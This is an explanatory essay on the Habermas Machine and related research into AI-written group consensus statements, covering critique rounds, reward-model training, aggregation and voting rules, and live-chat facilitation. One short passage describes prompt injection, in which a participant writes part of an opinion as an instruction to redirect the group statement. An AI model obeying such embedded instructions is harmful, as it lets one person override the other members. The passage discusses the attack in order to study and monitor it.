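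The researchers wanted people's own thoughts, so they disabled pasting and asked participants not to look anything up. A builder today has more reason to worry about borrowed opinions, because a participant can ask a chatbot for one and retype it in a minute or two. But asking people not to look anything up also means they can only argue from what they already know, and neither system checks facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

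The time limit was mainly for the benefit of the rest of the group, who could not go on until everyone had finished. If a participant ran out of time, the session moved on and the model wrote its candidates without that person's opinion. Participants had about a minute per candidate in the rating phase. The researchers removed anyone who ran out of time more than once, but still paid them in full.

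The instructions also warned participants that others might see their private opinions, though without their names, so some people may have softened their views. In one evaluation, participants did see each other's opinions and rated them alongside the model's statements.

According to the 2022 paper's main text, participants rated the position statement before writing their opinions, but according to its appendix, they rated it afterwards, just before the candidates. The order could matter, because someone who has just spent five minutes defending a view may rate the statement more firmly than someone who has only read the question. If the rating is supposed to show people's initial views, it should probably come before they write.

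Tessler and colleagues collected these ratings before the first question and again after the last to measure whether people had changed their minds. Each session took about an hour and covered three questions. For each question, participants went through the drafting and critique rounds, then answered a short survey about whether their views had changed.

Critiques take up time that could go to other questions. The 2022 sessions covered four questions in an hour or less. Tessler and colleagues also covered four in their experiment comparing the model with human mediators, which had no critique round. A builder who wants critiques can therefore expect to cover about a quarter fewer questions per session.

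### What the critiques add

Tessler and colleagues tested the critique round on three cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. In the final choice between the winning first draft and the winning revision, participants preferred the revision 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for statement length.

This doesn't prove that the critiques improved anything, because participants saw the revision last and had just worked to get it. People tend to value things more after working for them, which psychologists call effort justification.

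To rule this out, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before, then ranked a set of statements, only some of which a model had generated with the critiques in its input. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others, again after controlling for length. They had made the same effort for both kinds of statement and saw them at the same stage, so the content of the critiques must have made some difference.

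That difference may be smaller than the 64% to 68% suggests. The estimated effect is 0.34, with a standard error of 0.12. If this is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such comparisons, it corresponds to a preference of about 58%. Part of the preference in the main cohorts could then come from effort or from seeing the revision last, although the two tests differ somewhat.

The article is also not entirely clear about which statements the critique-based revisions were compared with. Its text describes statements from a model that was not given the critiques, while a figure caption calls them initial statements. If they were first drafts, the revisions had a second advantage, because the model's input for the revisions also included the group's previous winner. A builder repeating the experiment should give both versions of the model the previous winner and withhold only the critiques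 from one.

### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues measured how far each statement leaned towards the minority, to test whether critiques help everyone equally or mainly help the people whose views the first draft neglected.

They encoded each text as a list of 768 numbers, much as they had done to sort the questions by topic. For every question they also encoded two short reference texts, a "yes" text that agrees with the position statement and a "no" text that rejects it. The line between these two points runs from one side of the issue to the other, and any opinion or statement can be placed along it. If n and y are the encodings of the "no" and "yes" texts and e is the encoding of some other text, its position is, up to a choice of scale,

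position = (e − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|²

A text level with the "no" reference scores 0 and one level with the "yes" reference scores 1. The researchers then treated the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the positions of the members' opinions:

statement ≈ w₁ × opinion₁ + w₂ × opinion₂ + … + w₅ × opinion₅

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The total minority weight is the sum of the weights of the members on the less popular side. If all five members had equal weight in a statement, a minority of two would have a total weight of 0.4.

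Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If everyone in the majority were at 1 on a scale and everyone in the minority at 0, the initial statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. That is a shift of 7% of the distance between the two sides, and it leaves the statement clearly closer to the majority.

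Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority objects, and the revision then accommodates those objections. This is plausible, since dissenters have the most to complain about. Comparing the minority weights of statements written with and without critiques in the control cohort would test this directly, but the article does not give those figures.

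The measure is rough. The positions of participants' written opinions correlate with their ratings of the position statement at 0.64, so they account for only about 41% of the variation in those ratings. The measure also captures just one dimension of a statement. A text on speed limits could move towards "lower them" without including any of the dissenter's reasons. It could also accept the condition the dissenter cared about most and keep the same position.

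Although the revised statements leaned towards the minority, opinion in the groups shifted, on balance, towards the majority. The majority side gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority side. Dissenters may find it easier to join a majority that has made a concession to them, but the data does not show whether this is the reason.

The weighting matters for training because the model learns to revise from such texts. If the training revisions resemble those in the evaluation, they give the minority somewhat more weight than its share of the group. Collecting only first drafts would produce examples weighted by headcount. Some people would consider that fairer, though it could make dissenters less willing to accept the result.

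### Reading other people's opinions without a mediator

People also learn from a mediated statement what the rest of the group thinks, and that information, rather than the model's drafting, might be what brings them together. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of the model's statements.

The group agreement score, which here runs from 0 for an even split to 100 for unanimity, rose by about eight percentage points on average in the three mediated cohorts (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9). It didn't change among people who only read each other's opinions, and the difference between the two kinds of cohort was statistically significant.

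The average rise of eight points in group agreement is modest. When one member of a group of five switches from the minority to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, from 20 to 60 or from 60 to 100, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person in 25 switching. This was still enough to raise the share of unanimous groups in the first cohort from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Besides having a mediator, the mediated groups wrote critiques, which the opinion-reading groups did not. Having to comment on a statement might make people reconsider their view, whoever wrote the statement. One exploratory result counts against this explanation: groups converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the model's, even though those sessions had no critique round.

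Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood the design choices behind it, according to MINT's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*. If so, some of the convergence could come from the statements' apparent neutrality, which a paragraph by another participant would lack. The critique experiment avoids this problem because a model wrote both kinds of statement.

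The people who read each other's opinions couldn't reply to them, either. The experiment shows that mediation does more than reading other people's opinions does, but not how it compares with a conversation.

### Whether this counts as deliberation

Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that collective decisions become legitimate when free and equal citizens give one another reasons. By that standard the Habermas Machine has a problem, because its participants never answer one another's reasons. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, counts four points at which participants act, writing twice and evaluating twice, each time alone. His count leaves out the final choice between two statements, which participants also make alone. In his view, this isolation rules out deliberation from the start, because nobody can defend a position or test it against someone else's.

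On this account, only aggregation is left. The system takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. Palomo Hernández accepts that participants may reflect on their views during a session, but says private reflection is no substitute for public argument.

He also thinks the system's name misreads Habermas. In a 2022 article, Habermas describes agreement as something people must be open to when they argue, and he calls consensus itself "unattainable". A discussion can properly end with the two sides discovering that they cannot be reconciled. The Habermas Machine always produces a statement, and each session ends with members choosing which of two statements they prefer. Members can still reject a statement by giving it low ratings, so the data does record failure.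 But the final choice has no "neither" option, which would be easy to add.

In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people sitting in isolated pods and making policy only through the machine. He objects that the friction of a real argument is how people come to understand the values behind views they dislike. He also notes that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust the people they disagreed with. Future studies could measure this with a few extra survey questions, if participants knew enough about the other members to answer.

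Tessler and colleagues defend the design as a form of caucus mediation, which human mediators already practise. They point out that in open discussion some people talk more than others, some adopt extreme positions to gain influence, and some say what they think the group wants to hear. Private writing gives every member the same space. They concede that it loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, and they recommend using the system as one part of a larger process. Their virtual citizens' assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that normally precede such discussions.

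Some evidence suggests that participants did more than register fixed preferences. In the surveys after each question, they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's 30.1% of the time and had not changed 60.3% of the time. They also said, 66.6% of the time, that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. If these percentages have the same base, at least 26.9% of the time someone reported no change of view but still preferred the group's wording to their own. They may have been polite towards the group, or the statement may have put their view better than they had managed to in five minutes.

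In the citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups that had no contact with one another. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. Tessler and colleagues take the consistent shifts as a sign that the process helped shared views emerge.

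The model's statements could also have shifted opinions. The researchers checked whether opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups whose statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant relationship (p = 0.15). But the estimate was positive and came from roughly 125 group discussions, so a small effect remains possible.

The objection fits the 2022 system better than its successor. In the earlier system, participants could see each other's reasons only as phrases in the candidate statements, and could respond only with numerical ratings. In the later one, a member can write a critique that disputes another member's reason, and the revised statement can respond to it. This is an exchange of reasons, though it is anonymous, paraphrased by the model and limited to a single turn.

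Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, also place the Habermas Machine somewhere between a poll and a discussion. An ordinary poll collects instinctive answers to fixed options, and a deliberative poll collects more considered ones after people have talked. The Habermas Machine lets people answer in their own words, reflect and revise. Revel and Pénigaud would use the resulting statements to show a group which directions are open to it, and they warn against treating them as binding decisions. This limited role seems about right, because the text took 15 minutes to produce and nobody has had to defend it aloud.

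### Live discussion and the data it could provide

The dispute matters in practice to anyone collecting training data, because a reward model trained on private sessions learns to predict what people will accept before they have talked to each other. Members of a real citizens' assembly may talk for days before they draft anything, and by then some will have changed their minds or hardened their positions. The reward model's predictions could be wrong for those members.

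Experiments with live discussion are now practical because newer models respond quickly enough to take part. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget among charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately proposed a split between three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then proposed a split again. The donations were real and totaled $7,200, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

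The first study compared three models as facilitators, and the second compared two styles of facilitation with having no facilitator. Facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either study. Participants still preferred having one, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation did not become more balanced.

This doesn't contradict the results of Tessler and colleagues, because the task left little room for improvement. After the first round's discussion, the median group already scored 91.1 out of 100 for agreement. Dividing money between eye care and rainforests is also less divisive than Brexit, and participants could settle on a split between their preferred ones. They also had an incentive to agree. A builder should avoid such an incentive when collecting training data, since it might lead people to endorse a statement they would otherwise reject.

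The facilitators did affect where the money went. Compared with groups without a facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitation and 3.8 points less with the other. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals when summarising the discussion, making them look more established than they were. A model that drafts consensus statements could do the same with an unusual opinion, and the agreement ratings might not reveal it.

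The chats also produced little text. Without a facilitator, a group of three wrote about 134 words in five minutes, or 45 words per person, in messages of about nine words each. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments averaged 65 words in the same time, so replacing the written opinions with a short chat would give the reward model less text to work from. Longer chats would produce more text, but some members would still say much more than others.

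In the first study, the facilitators Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80% of the words in their groups' discussions. A consensus-writing model trained on such transcripts would learn largely from another model's summaries of what people said. Live groups are also vulnerable to dropouts. Parisi and colleagues discarded a whole group's data if one member dropped out, and between 15% and 21% of the people they recruited were not in the final sample.

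Some designs fall between private writing and live chat, letting people see one another's contributions without conversing. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe an open-source platform that organisers can assemble from modules. Participants can write comments, vote on other people's, see how the group's answers are distributed, and answer questions from a chatbot that prompts them to examine their own views. Organisers can export all the responses as a spreadsheet.

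Votes on comments are nearly in the form a reward model needs, because each vote can pair a person's own opinion with a text and their judgment of it. But the texts are other individuals' opinions, so the training data would contain few attempts at compromise. The votes also tend to be incomplete. Revel and Pénigaud note that most people on such platforms vote on only a small share of the comments, and the software has to estimate the rest.

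| Design | What members see of each other's views | Data for training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinions (Bakker and colleagues) | The model's statements | Opinions, statements, ratings | No objections to learn from |
| Private opinions and critiques (Tessler and colleagues) | The model's first and revised statements | The same, plus critiques, revisions, rankings and a choice between drafts | Fewer questions per session |
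| Comments and votes (Pei and colleagues) | One another's comments and overall results | Opinions, votes on other people's comments | No consensus statements |
| Live chat (Parisi and colleagues) | The whole conversation | Transcripts, positions before and after | Little text per person, and members influence one another |

None of these designs shows how discussion changes what people will accept, but a combination of them could. Participants would first write private opinions and rate a set of candidates, as they do now. They would then discuss the question for ten minutes without a facilitator and rate the same candidates again. The private opinions would still be independent of one another, and any change in the ratings would come from the discussion or from reading the candidates a second time. To measure the effect of the second reading, a few groups would reread and rate the candidates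 again without talking. If discussion changed the ratings very little, builders could keep collecting data privately and use the ten minutes for another question.

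## Generating candidate statements and choosing which ones to show

A model can write dozens of statements in the time it takes a participant to judge one. In the training sessions that Bakker and colleagues ran, each group rated six candidates per question. If all six oppose lower speed limits, researchers can learn from the ratings which version of that view people like best, but not whether a supporter of lower limits would have accepted a compromise. The candidates therefore have to be good enough to be worth rating and different enough from each other for the ratings to be informative.

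### Getting usable candidates from an untrained model

Chinchilla generated the first candidates zero-shot, using only the citizens' jury prompt, and could write very poor statements this way. In a later comparison of models, the zero-shot model answered the question about subsidising house prices with "No" and one sentence saying that the government should not do it, without giving reasons. This matched the view of only one of the five participants, as the other four were broadly in favour.

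Once participants had rated a first batch of statements, Bakker and colleagues used some of the better ones as examples in a few-shot prompt. They preferred these to examples of their own, which might not have resembled what participants write. To pick an example, they kept the candidates with an average quality rating above neutral, ranked them by the group's agreement, and drew one at random from the top ten. They did this separately for candidates based on three, four and five opinions, so that each prompt contained one example for each number of opinions. They drew new examples for each new candidate's prompt.

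The researchers used agreement ratings in this step, although they left them out when choosing texts for fine-tuning. The risk of favoring popular stances is smaller here because the examples in a prompt influence only one candidate and the next candidate gets different ones, whereas fine-tuning on popular stances would change everything the model writes afterwards.

The examples may have added more variety than quality. In the final evaluation, participants showed no preference for few-shot statements over zero-shot ones. A builder with a current model could probably skip this step and start from a good prompt, as long as the statements are not all alike.

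In the second round of data collection, the fine-tuned model took over generating the candidate statements. It used the zero-shot prompt because it no longer needed examples of consensus statements.

### How 48 statements become six

For some of the six candidates, the software silently left out one or two of the group's five opinions so that the writing model would learn to handle groups of different sizes. The fine-tuned model generated 16 candidates each from five, four and three opinions, 48 in all. The reward model scored them, and the software selected two from each set of 16 to show to the group. It selected each of the two with a different rule for combining the members' predicted scores. For example, one rule might give more weight to the least satisfied member than the other did. Using two rules was meant to make the selection more varied, but both can easily pick the same statement,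 and the paper does not explain what happened when they did.

No reward model existed yet in the first round, so the prompted model wrote two candidates for each number of opinions, and participants rated all six.

The 16 candidates differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. At each step, it draws the next token (a word or part of a word) from the smallest set of most probable tokens that together cover 80% of the total probability. This technique, called nucleus sampling, rules out very unlikely continuations but still allows the text to vary.

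The software also shuffled the opinions before generating each candidate. An opinion's position in the prompt may affect how much of it ends up in the statement, and with a fixed order any advantage would go to the same participant in all 16 candidates. Five opinions can appear in 120 different orders, and drawing a new order each time spreads any advantage among the participants. It also makes the candidates more varied. Shuffling doesn't make any single candidate fair, because the model still wrote it from one particular order.

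When the reward model chooses which candidates to show, participants never see the good statements it scores too low, so their ratings can't correct those mistakes in the next round of training. Their ratings can correct the model when it scores a poor statement too highly, because participants see that statement and rate it down. The first round offers some protection, because its candidates were shown without this selection and Bakker and colleagues kept the data when they trained the final reward model. A builder who plans more rounds could reserve one or two of the six places for randomly drawn candidates.

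### Training the reward model on pairs

The reward model takes the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and produces a single score. Bakker and colleagues turned the 1-to-7 agreement ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which of two candidates a participant had rated higher, rather than to match the ratings directly.

This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. One person may give a 6 to any acceptable statement while another keeps it for statements they love, but both prefer a statement they rate 6 to one they rate 3.

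The paper names the training objective only as standard cross-entropy loss. For a participant with opinion o who prefers candidate a to candidate b, that usually means

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a, o) − r(b, o)))) ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability the model gives the participant's actual choice. If the model scores both candidates equally, this probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred candidate 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

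Six ratings make 15 pairs, but many of them provide little information. The paper's main text says the researchers removed only ties, while the appendix describes a stricter filter that removed every pair whose ratings were one point or less apart. The researchers had also tried removing only ties, but training was faster and predictions were better with the stricter filter, even when the test pairs included one-point differences. A gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" can easily come from a participant's changing mood, and these pairs apparently added more noise than information.

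The filter discards many pairs. Someone who rates six candidates 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4 provides 15 pairs, of which only three are at least two points apart. Over both rounds, the filter left 10,434 pairs for training. About 1,000 participants in the training sessions passed the consistency check. If each of them rated six candidates on four questions, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for validation, there were nearly 50,000 pairs before filtering. On this rough estimate, the filter kept only about one in five, so participants liked the two candidates in most pairs about equally.

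The second round produced fewer pairs than the first (3,795 compared with 6,639) but about 50% more fine-tuning examples. The round may have been smaller, with a larger share of good statements. Better candidates could also have caused the drop, because few pairs differ by two points when people like everything they see. A pipeline that improves its candidates may therefore need more participants in each round, or more varied candidates, to collect the same number of useful pairs.

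Pairs from the same participant also overlap, so the number 10,434 makes the dataset look larger than it is. Each participant's 15 pairs come from only six judgments, and the same statement appears in many of them. The final reward model started to overfit, fitting the training data at the expense of new cases, before completing one pass through the pairs.

Bakker and colleagues compared the reward model with several simple rules. One always picked the longer candidate, and others picked the candidate that shared more words or phrases with the participant's opinion. The reward model predicted people's choices better than any of these rules, so it had learned to use more than length and shared wording. The second round of data improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

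Tessler and colleagues built their pairs from rankings. A participant who ranks four statements provides six pairs with no ties. This yields more pairs per statement shown, but it also forces people to choose between statements they like equally, and the resulting pairs look the same as those that reflect a strong preference. The researchers also trained their reward model to predict whether a participant had given a statement a high or a low quality rating.

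### Combining the members' scores

To combine the members' predicted scores, Bakker and colleagues used a formula from welfare economics, which has long studied how to judge an outcome that is good for some people and bad for others. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted scores, the welfare of the group is

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which the paper calls utilitarian. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the Bernoulli-Nash rule replaces it with the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This limit is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

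Suppose a group of three would give one candidate scores of 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Scores 7, 7, 1 | Scores 5, 5, 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5.00 | 4.67 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Product (α = 1) | 49 | 100 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Minimum (α → ∞) | 1 | 4 | 5, 5, 4 |

Two of the three members love the first candidate and the third rejects it, while nobody loves or dislikes the second. The first has the higher average because the two members' enthusiasm outweighs the third's objection. The second wins once α rises above about 0.3, so in this case even a mild aversion to inequality is enough to favour the compromise.

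During training, the researchers drew α at random from a distribution covering this range, so that the data would include candidates that suited different rules. Users of the finished system can also change α without retraining the writing model, because the rule only affects which of the model's 16 candidates the system selects. This flexibility was one reason for reranking candidates instead of training the writing model to maximise a score directly. Reranked statements also won more agreement than single samples from the same model.

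### Why changing the rule made no reliable difference

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule mattered to real groups. They used the same model with the average, the product and the minimum, and asked participants to rate the statements each rule selected. The statements selected for their average did not have the highest average rating, and those selected for their minimum did not have the highest minimum. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the result was the opposite of what was expected, because the statements selected for their average had a higher minimum rating than those selected for their minimum.

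Their explanation is that selecting for the average already raises the agreement of the least satisfied members, so the rules mostly lead to similar results. An example in the appendix shows how this can happen. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only the third was in favour. Three of the models wrote statements that received these agreement ratings:

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Product | Minimum |
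|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban at home, but a ban in public places | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 735 | 3 |
| A ban at home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 192 | 2 |
| A ban at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 108 | 2 |

The first statement wins under every rule. The dissenter disagreed with it, but less than some of the others disagreed with a full ban. The rules pick different winners when one candidate scores 7, 7, 1 and another scores 5, 5, 4, but such pairs may be rare among 16 samples from one model.

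The way the reward model learns may be another reason. Every training pair compares two ratings by the same person, so the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for one opinion. If the model added 3 to every score for one opinion, the loss would stay the same. The ranking by average would also stay the same, because every candidate's average would rise equally. But the minimum rule depends on which member is least satisfied, and the training pairs never compare members. The reward model could score every candidate high for one member and low for another, and the minimum rule would then use only the second member's scores. The product has a similar weakness.

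The minimum is also more sensitive to error in general, because it depends on a single prediction, while an average evens out some of the errors in five. So although the choice of rule made no detectable difference with this reward model, these candidates and these perhaps rather homogeneous groups, it may matter in other conditions. A builder who wants to protect dissenters should first check that the candidates include real compromises and that the reward model can identify a member who would be unhappy with a statement.

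### Why the Habermas Machine counts rankings

Averaging ratings rewards exaggeration, which is partly why Tessler and colleagues moved to rankings. Suppose two people rate statement X at 5 and statement Y at 4, while a third rates X at 4 and Y at 5. X wins on average, 4.67 to 4.33. If the third person claims to rate X at 1 and Y at 7, Y wins, 5 to 3.67. When only the order counts, X wins two votes to one however much the third person exaggerates.

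In the Habermas Machine, people who wanted more influence would have to exaggerate in their written opinions, since the reward model predicts their scores from what they write. Converting those scores to rankings limits the effect, because an exaggerated opinion may change the predicted order of the candidates for that person but cannot make their vote count for more than anyone else's. Rankings also suit what the reward model learns, because they only require it to compare candidates for the same person.

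The system then needs a way to count the rankings that can handle near-identical candidates. These are rare in elections, but a language model that writes 16 statements from the same opinions will often produce them.

Suppose a model writes four statements for a group of five. Three are versions of a statement that supports keeping the speed limits, and the fourth supports lowering them. Three members prefer all three versions to the fourth statement, but each has a different favorite. The other two members like the fourth best. If only first choices count, the fourth wins with two votes to one for each of the others, even though a majority prefers any of the others to it.

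Awarding points for each place in the ranking can cause the opposite problem. Suppose three members prefer lower limits, the other two want to keep them, and all five rank the three versions of the statement that keeps the limits in the same order. If first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1, the statement that lowers the limits gets 9 points from its three supporters and none from the other two. The best of the three versions gets 6 points from its two supporters and 6 for coming second with the other three members. It wins with 12 points, though it would have lost by three votes to two if it had been the only version.

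Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because they wanted a rule with independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of a candidate neither helps nor harms it. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Wikimedia Foundation, the Debian software project and Sweden's Pirate Party among the organisations that adopted the method.

The method starts by comparing every pair of candidates and counting how many members prefer each. A candidate that beats all the others head-to-head wins outright. In the first speed-limit example, each version that keeps the limits beats the rival by three votes to two, so the rival cannot win.

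Sometimes no candidate statement beats all the others. Suppose four of nine people rank three statements A, B, C, another three rank them B, C, A, and the remaining two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves such cycles by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B also has a strength of 6, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above B as well and wins.

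Software for small groups also needs a tie-breaking rule, because with five voters and three candidates, a cycle always leaves at least two candidates tied on this measure. The method's running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates, but it is negligible for 16.

The protection against clones is narrow, because statements count as clones only if nobody ranks another candidate between them. If one member puts another candidate between two versions of the same statement, perhaps because of a single phrase, the guarantee no longer applies. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* therefore calls the property brittle and cites an election in which near-clones change the Schulze winner.

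Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, examine a stricter condition, which requires the choice among clones to depend only on how people rank those clones. Most of the common clone-independent rules they study do not meet it. This matters less for consensus statements, because if the versions really are interchangeable, it makes little difference which one wins.

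### Whether the rule protects minorities

Rankings discard the strength of people's preferences, which can work against a dissenter. In the earlier example, two of the three members prefer the candidate with scores of 7, 7 and 1 to the one with 5, 5 and 4, so it wins by two votes to one even though the third member strongly rejects it. The Schulze method is resistant to exaggeration, but it also ignores how strong a sincere objection is.

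*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that a majoritarian rule of this kind is a poor way to find common ground. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins, even if the other two rank it last. The minority weights that Tessler and colleagues measured are averages over many groups, so they don't guarantee any weight to the minority in a particular group.

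The paper recommends the proportional veto core, a condition from the 1980s that lets every subgroup block statements in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In a group of five with 16 candidates, each member can block their three least favourite, because they prefer at least 13 others to each of those. Two members together can block a statement if they both prefer the same ten others to it.

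A simple procedure satisfies this condition. The members take turns, and each strikes out the three remaining candidates they like least. After five turns, only one of the 16 candidates is left, and it becomes the group's statement. The Habermas Machine could simulate this procedure using its reward model's predictions.

The paper illustrates the difference with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, a clone-proof rule effectively treats the election as a contest between two candidates, and the insulting statement wins. Under the proportional veto core, the minority can block that statement because they prefer the other 99% of the statements.

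In experiments with preferences that ChatGPT generated for a range of personas, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard. Simulated personas may be more stubborn or more predictable than people, so this doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real groups. A veto rule has problems too. A participant can veto three good candidates by clicking carelessly, and the remaining statement may be one that nobody dislikes because it has very little content. Comparing the two rules on the published Habermas Machine data would be useful.

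The choice of rule also affects the training data, because participants critique the statement that wins the first vote. If the rule favours the majority, more of the objections will probably come from the minority, and the model will learn to revise statements in response to those objections. Under a veto rule, the first winner might already be a compromise, and people on both sides might criticise it for being vague.

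No rule can select a statement that the model never wrote, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* also asks whether 16 candidates are enough. It relaxes the condition by an allowance ε, so that a coalition has to prefer that much more of what the model could write before it can block a statement. To have a probability of 1 − δ that at least one sampled statement meets the relaxed condition, it is enough to sample

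m = ln(1/δ) / ε

statements. For 16 samples and a probability of 95%, ε comes to about 0.19. One member of a group of five could then block a statement only by preferring about 99% of everything the model might write, which is hardly any protection. With 64 samples, ε falls to about 0.05 and the threshold to about 85%. The Habermas Machine does generate 64 statements in its four simulated elections, but each election discards 15 of its 16 by majority rule before anyone sees them.

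These figures are guarantees for the worst case, and most groups would probably do better. Generating more statements takes little compute, so a builder has little reason to stop at 16. But how much the vetoes help depends on what the model tends to write. If nine out of ten of its statements side with the majority, a dissenter who strikes out the worst fifth will still be left mostly with statements they dislike. The paper therefore stresses that participants should find the model's range of statements broadly acceptable before any vetoes.

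### How one participant's wording can sway a candidate

The writing model uses each participant's text to draft the candidates, and the reward model uses it again to predict that participant's vote. The voting rule gives each member one equal vote, but no similar rule limits how much one person's opinion influences the drafts, so a clear, forceful paragraph can shape all 16 of them.

On the house-price question, for example, the fine-tuned model's statement opened by saying that the government should subsidise house prices, then repeated the third participant's opinion almost word for word. The statement was meant to represent five people, but it kept the first-person sentence "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". The reward model had picked this statement from 16 candidates. The few-shot model's statement on the same question was mostly a copy of the second participant's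 opinion.

Copying is not always bad. The third participant and some of the others wanted conditional subsidies, so this paragraph may have been fairly close to what most of the group would accept. But it didn't mention wages, although one participant wanted subsidies for as long as wages stayed low, and it left out the opponent's objections. To catch such cases, a builder could measure how many phrases each candidate shares with each opinion and reject candidates that draw almost entirely on one.

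People can also deliberately try to exploit the system. In a prompt-injection attack, someone writes text that changes a model's behaviour, for example by phrasing part of an opinion as an instruction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. One participant's text can redirect the consensus, and how well an attack works depends on the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetoric.

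Builders could use the silent omissions in the training sessions to monitor how much each opinion influences the candidate statements. If the software leaves out opinions at random, a builder can compare candidates written with and without a particular opinion. When leaving out one of five opinions changes the statement much more than leaving out any of the others, that opinion probably has too much influence, whether its author intended this or just wrote well.

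## Collecting ratings and discarding unreliable ones

After the software picks six candidate statements, the group's members rate them, and both models learn from the ratings. Someone who clicks at random can keep a good statement out of the training set or train the reward model on a preference that nobody holds. To find such people, Bakker and colleagues showed every candidate twice and dropped participants whose two sets of ratings didn't match. This check catches random clicking, but it also removes some careful participants, and a bot could easily pass it.

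### The rating task

Participants see one candidate at a time, below the question and their own opinion, and use drop-down menus to rate their agreement with it and its quality. The reward model later predicts the agreement score from the same three texts.

Participants go through all the candidates in a random order, then again in a new one. With six candidates for each of four questions, that makes 48 screens and 96 scores, plus an agreement score for each of the four position statements. Each participant therefore makes 100 choices from drop-down menus in an hour or less, besides writing four opinions, so some participants probably lose focus.

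The time limit of about 60 seconds per candidate probably covers both showings, because otherwise four questions could take up to 76 minutes, longer than any session was meant to last. If so, raters have about 30 seconds per showing to read a statement and choose two scores, which is enough for a short paragraph. The Habermas Machine's statements average 126 words, and many people need half a minute just to read that much. A builder whose model writes at that length should allow more time, or the rule that removes anyone who runs out of time more than once will mostly remove slow readers.

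Bakker and colleagues removed participants who reported harmful content and paid them in full, so each of the nine mistaken reports left a group one member short. Asking participants to confirm their report with a second click would have prevented most of these removals.

### Why agreement and quality have separate scores

Agreement scores train the reward model, and quality scores determine which examples the writing model learns from. This only works if people can rate a statement as well written even when they disagree with it.

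There is some evidence that participants can judge quality separately from agreement. When the model wrote a statement without seeing a participant's opinion, that person's agreement fell but their quality score barely changed. But reranking, which selects statements only for predicted agreement, also raised quality scores. People may agree more readily with well-written statements, or they may call a statement well written because they agree with it. Bakker and colleagues could not tell which, and they worried that if quality stands in for agreement, confident and authoritative participants could gain extra influence over the result.

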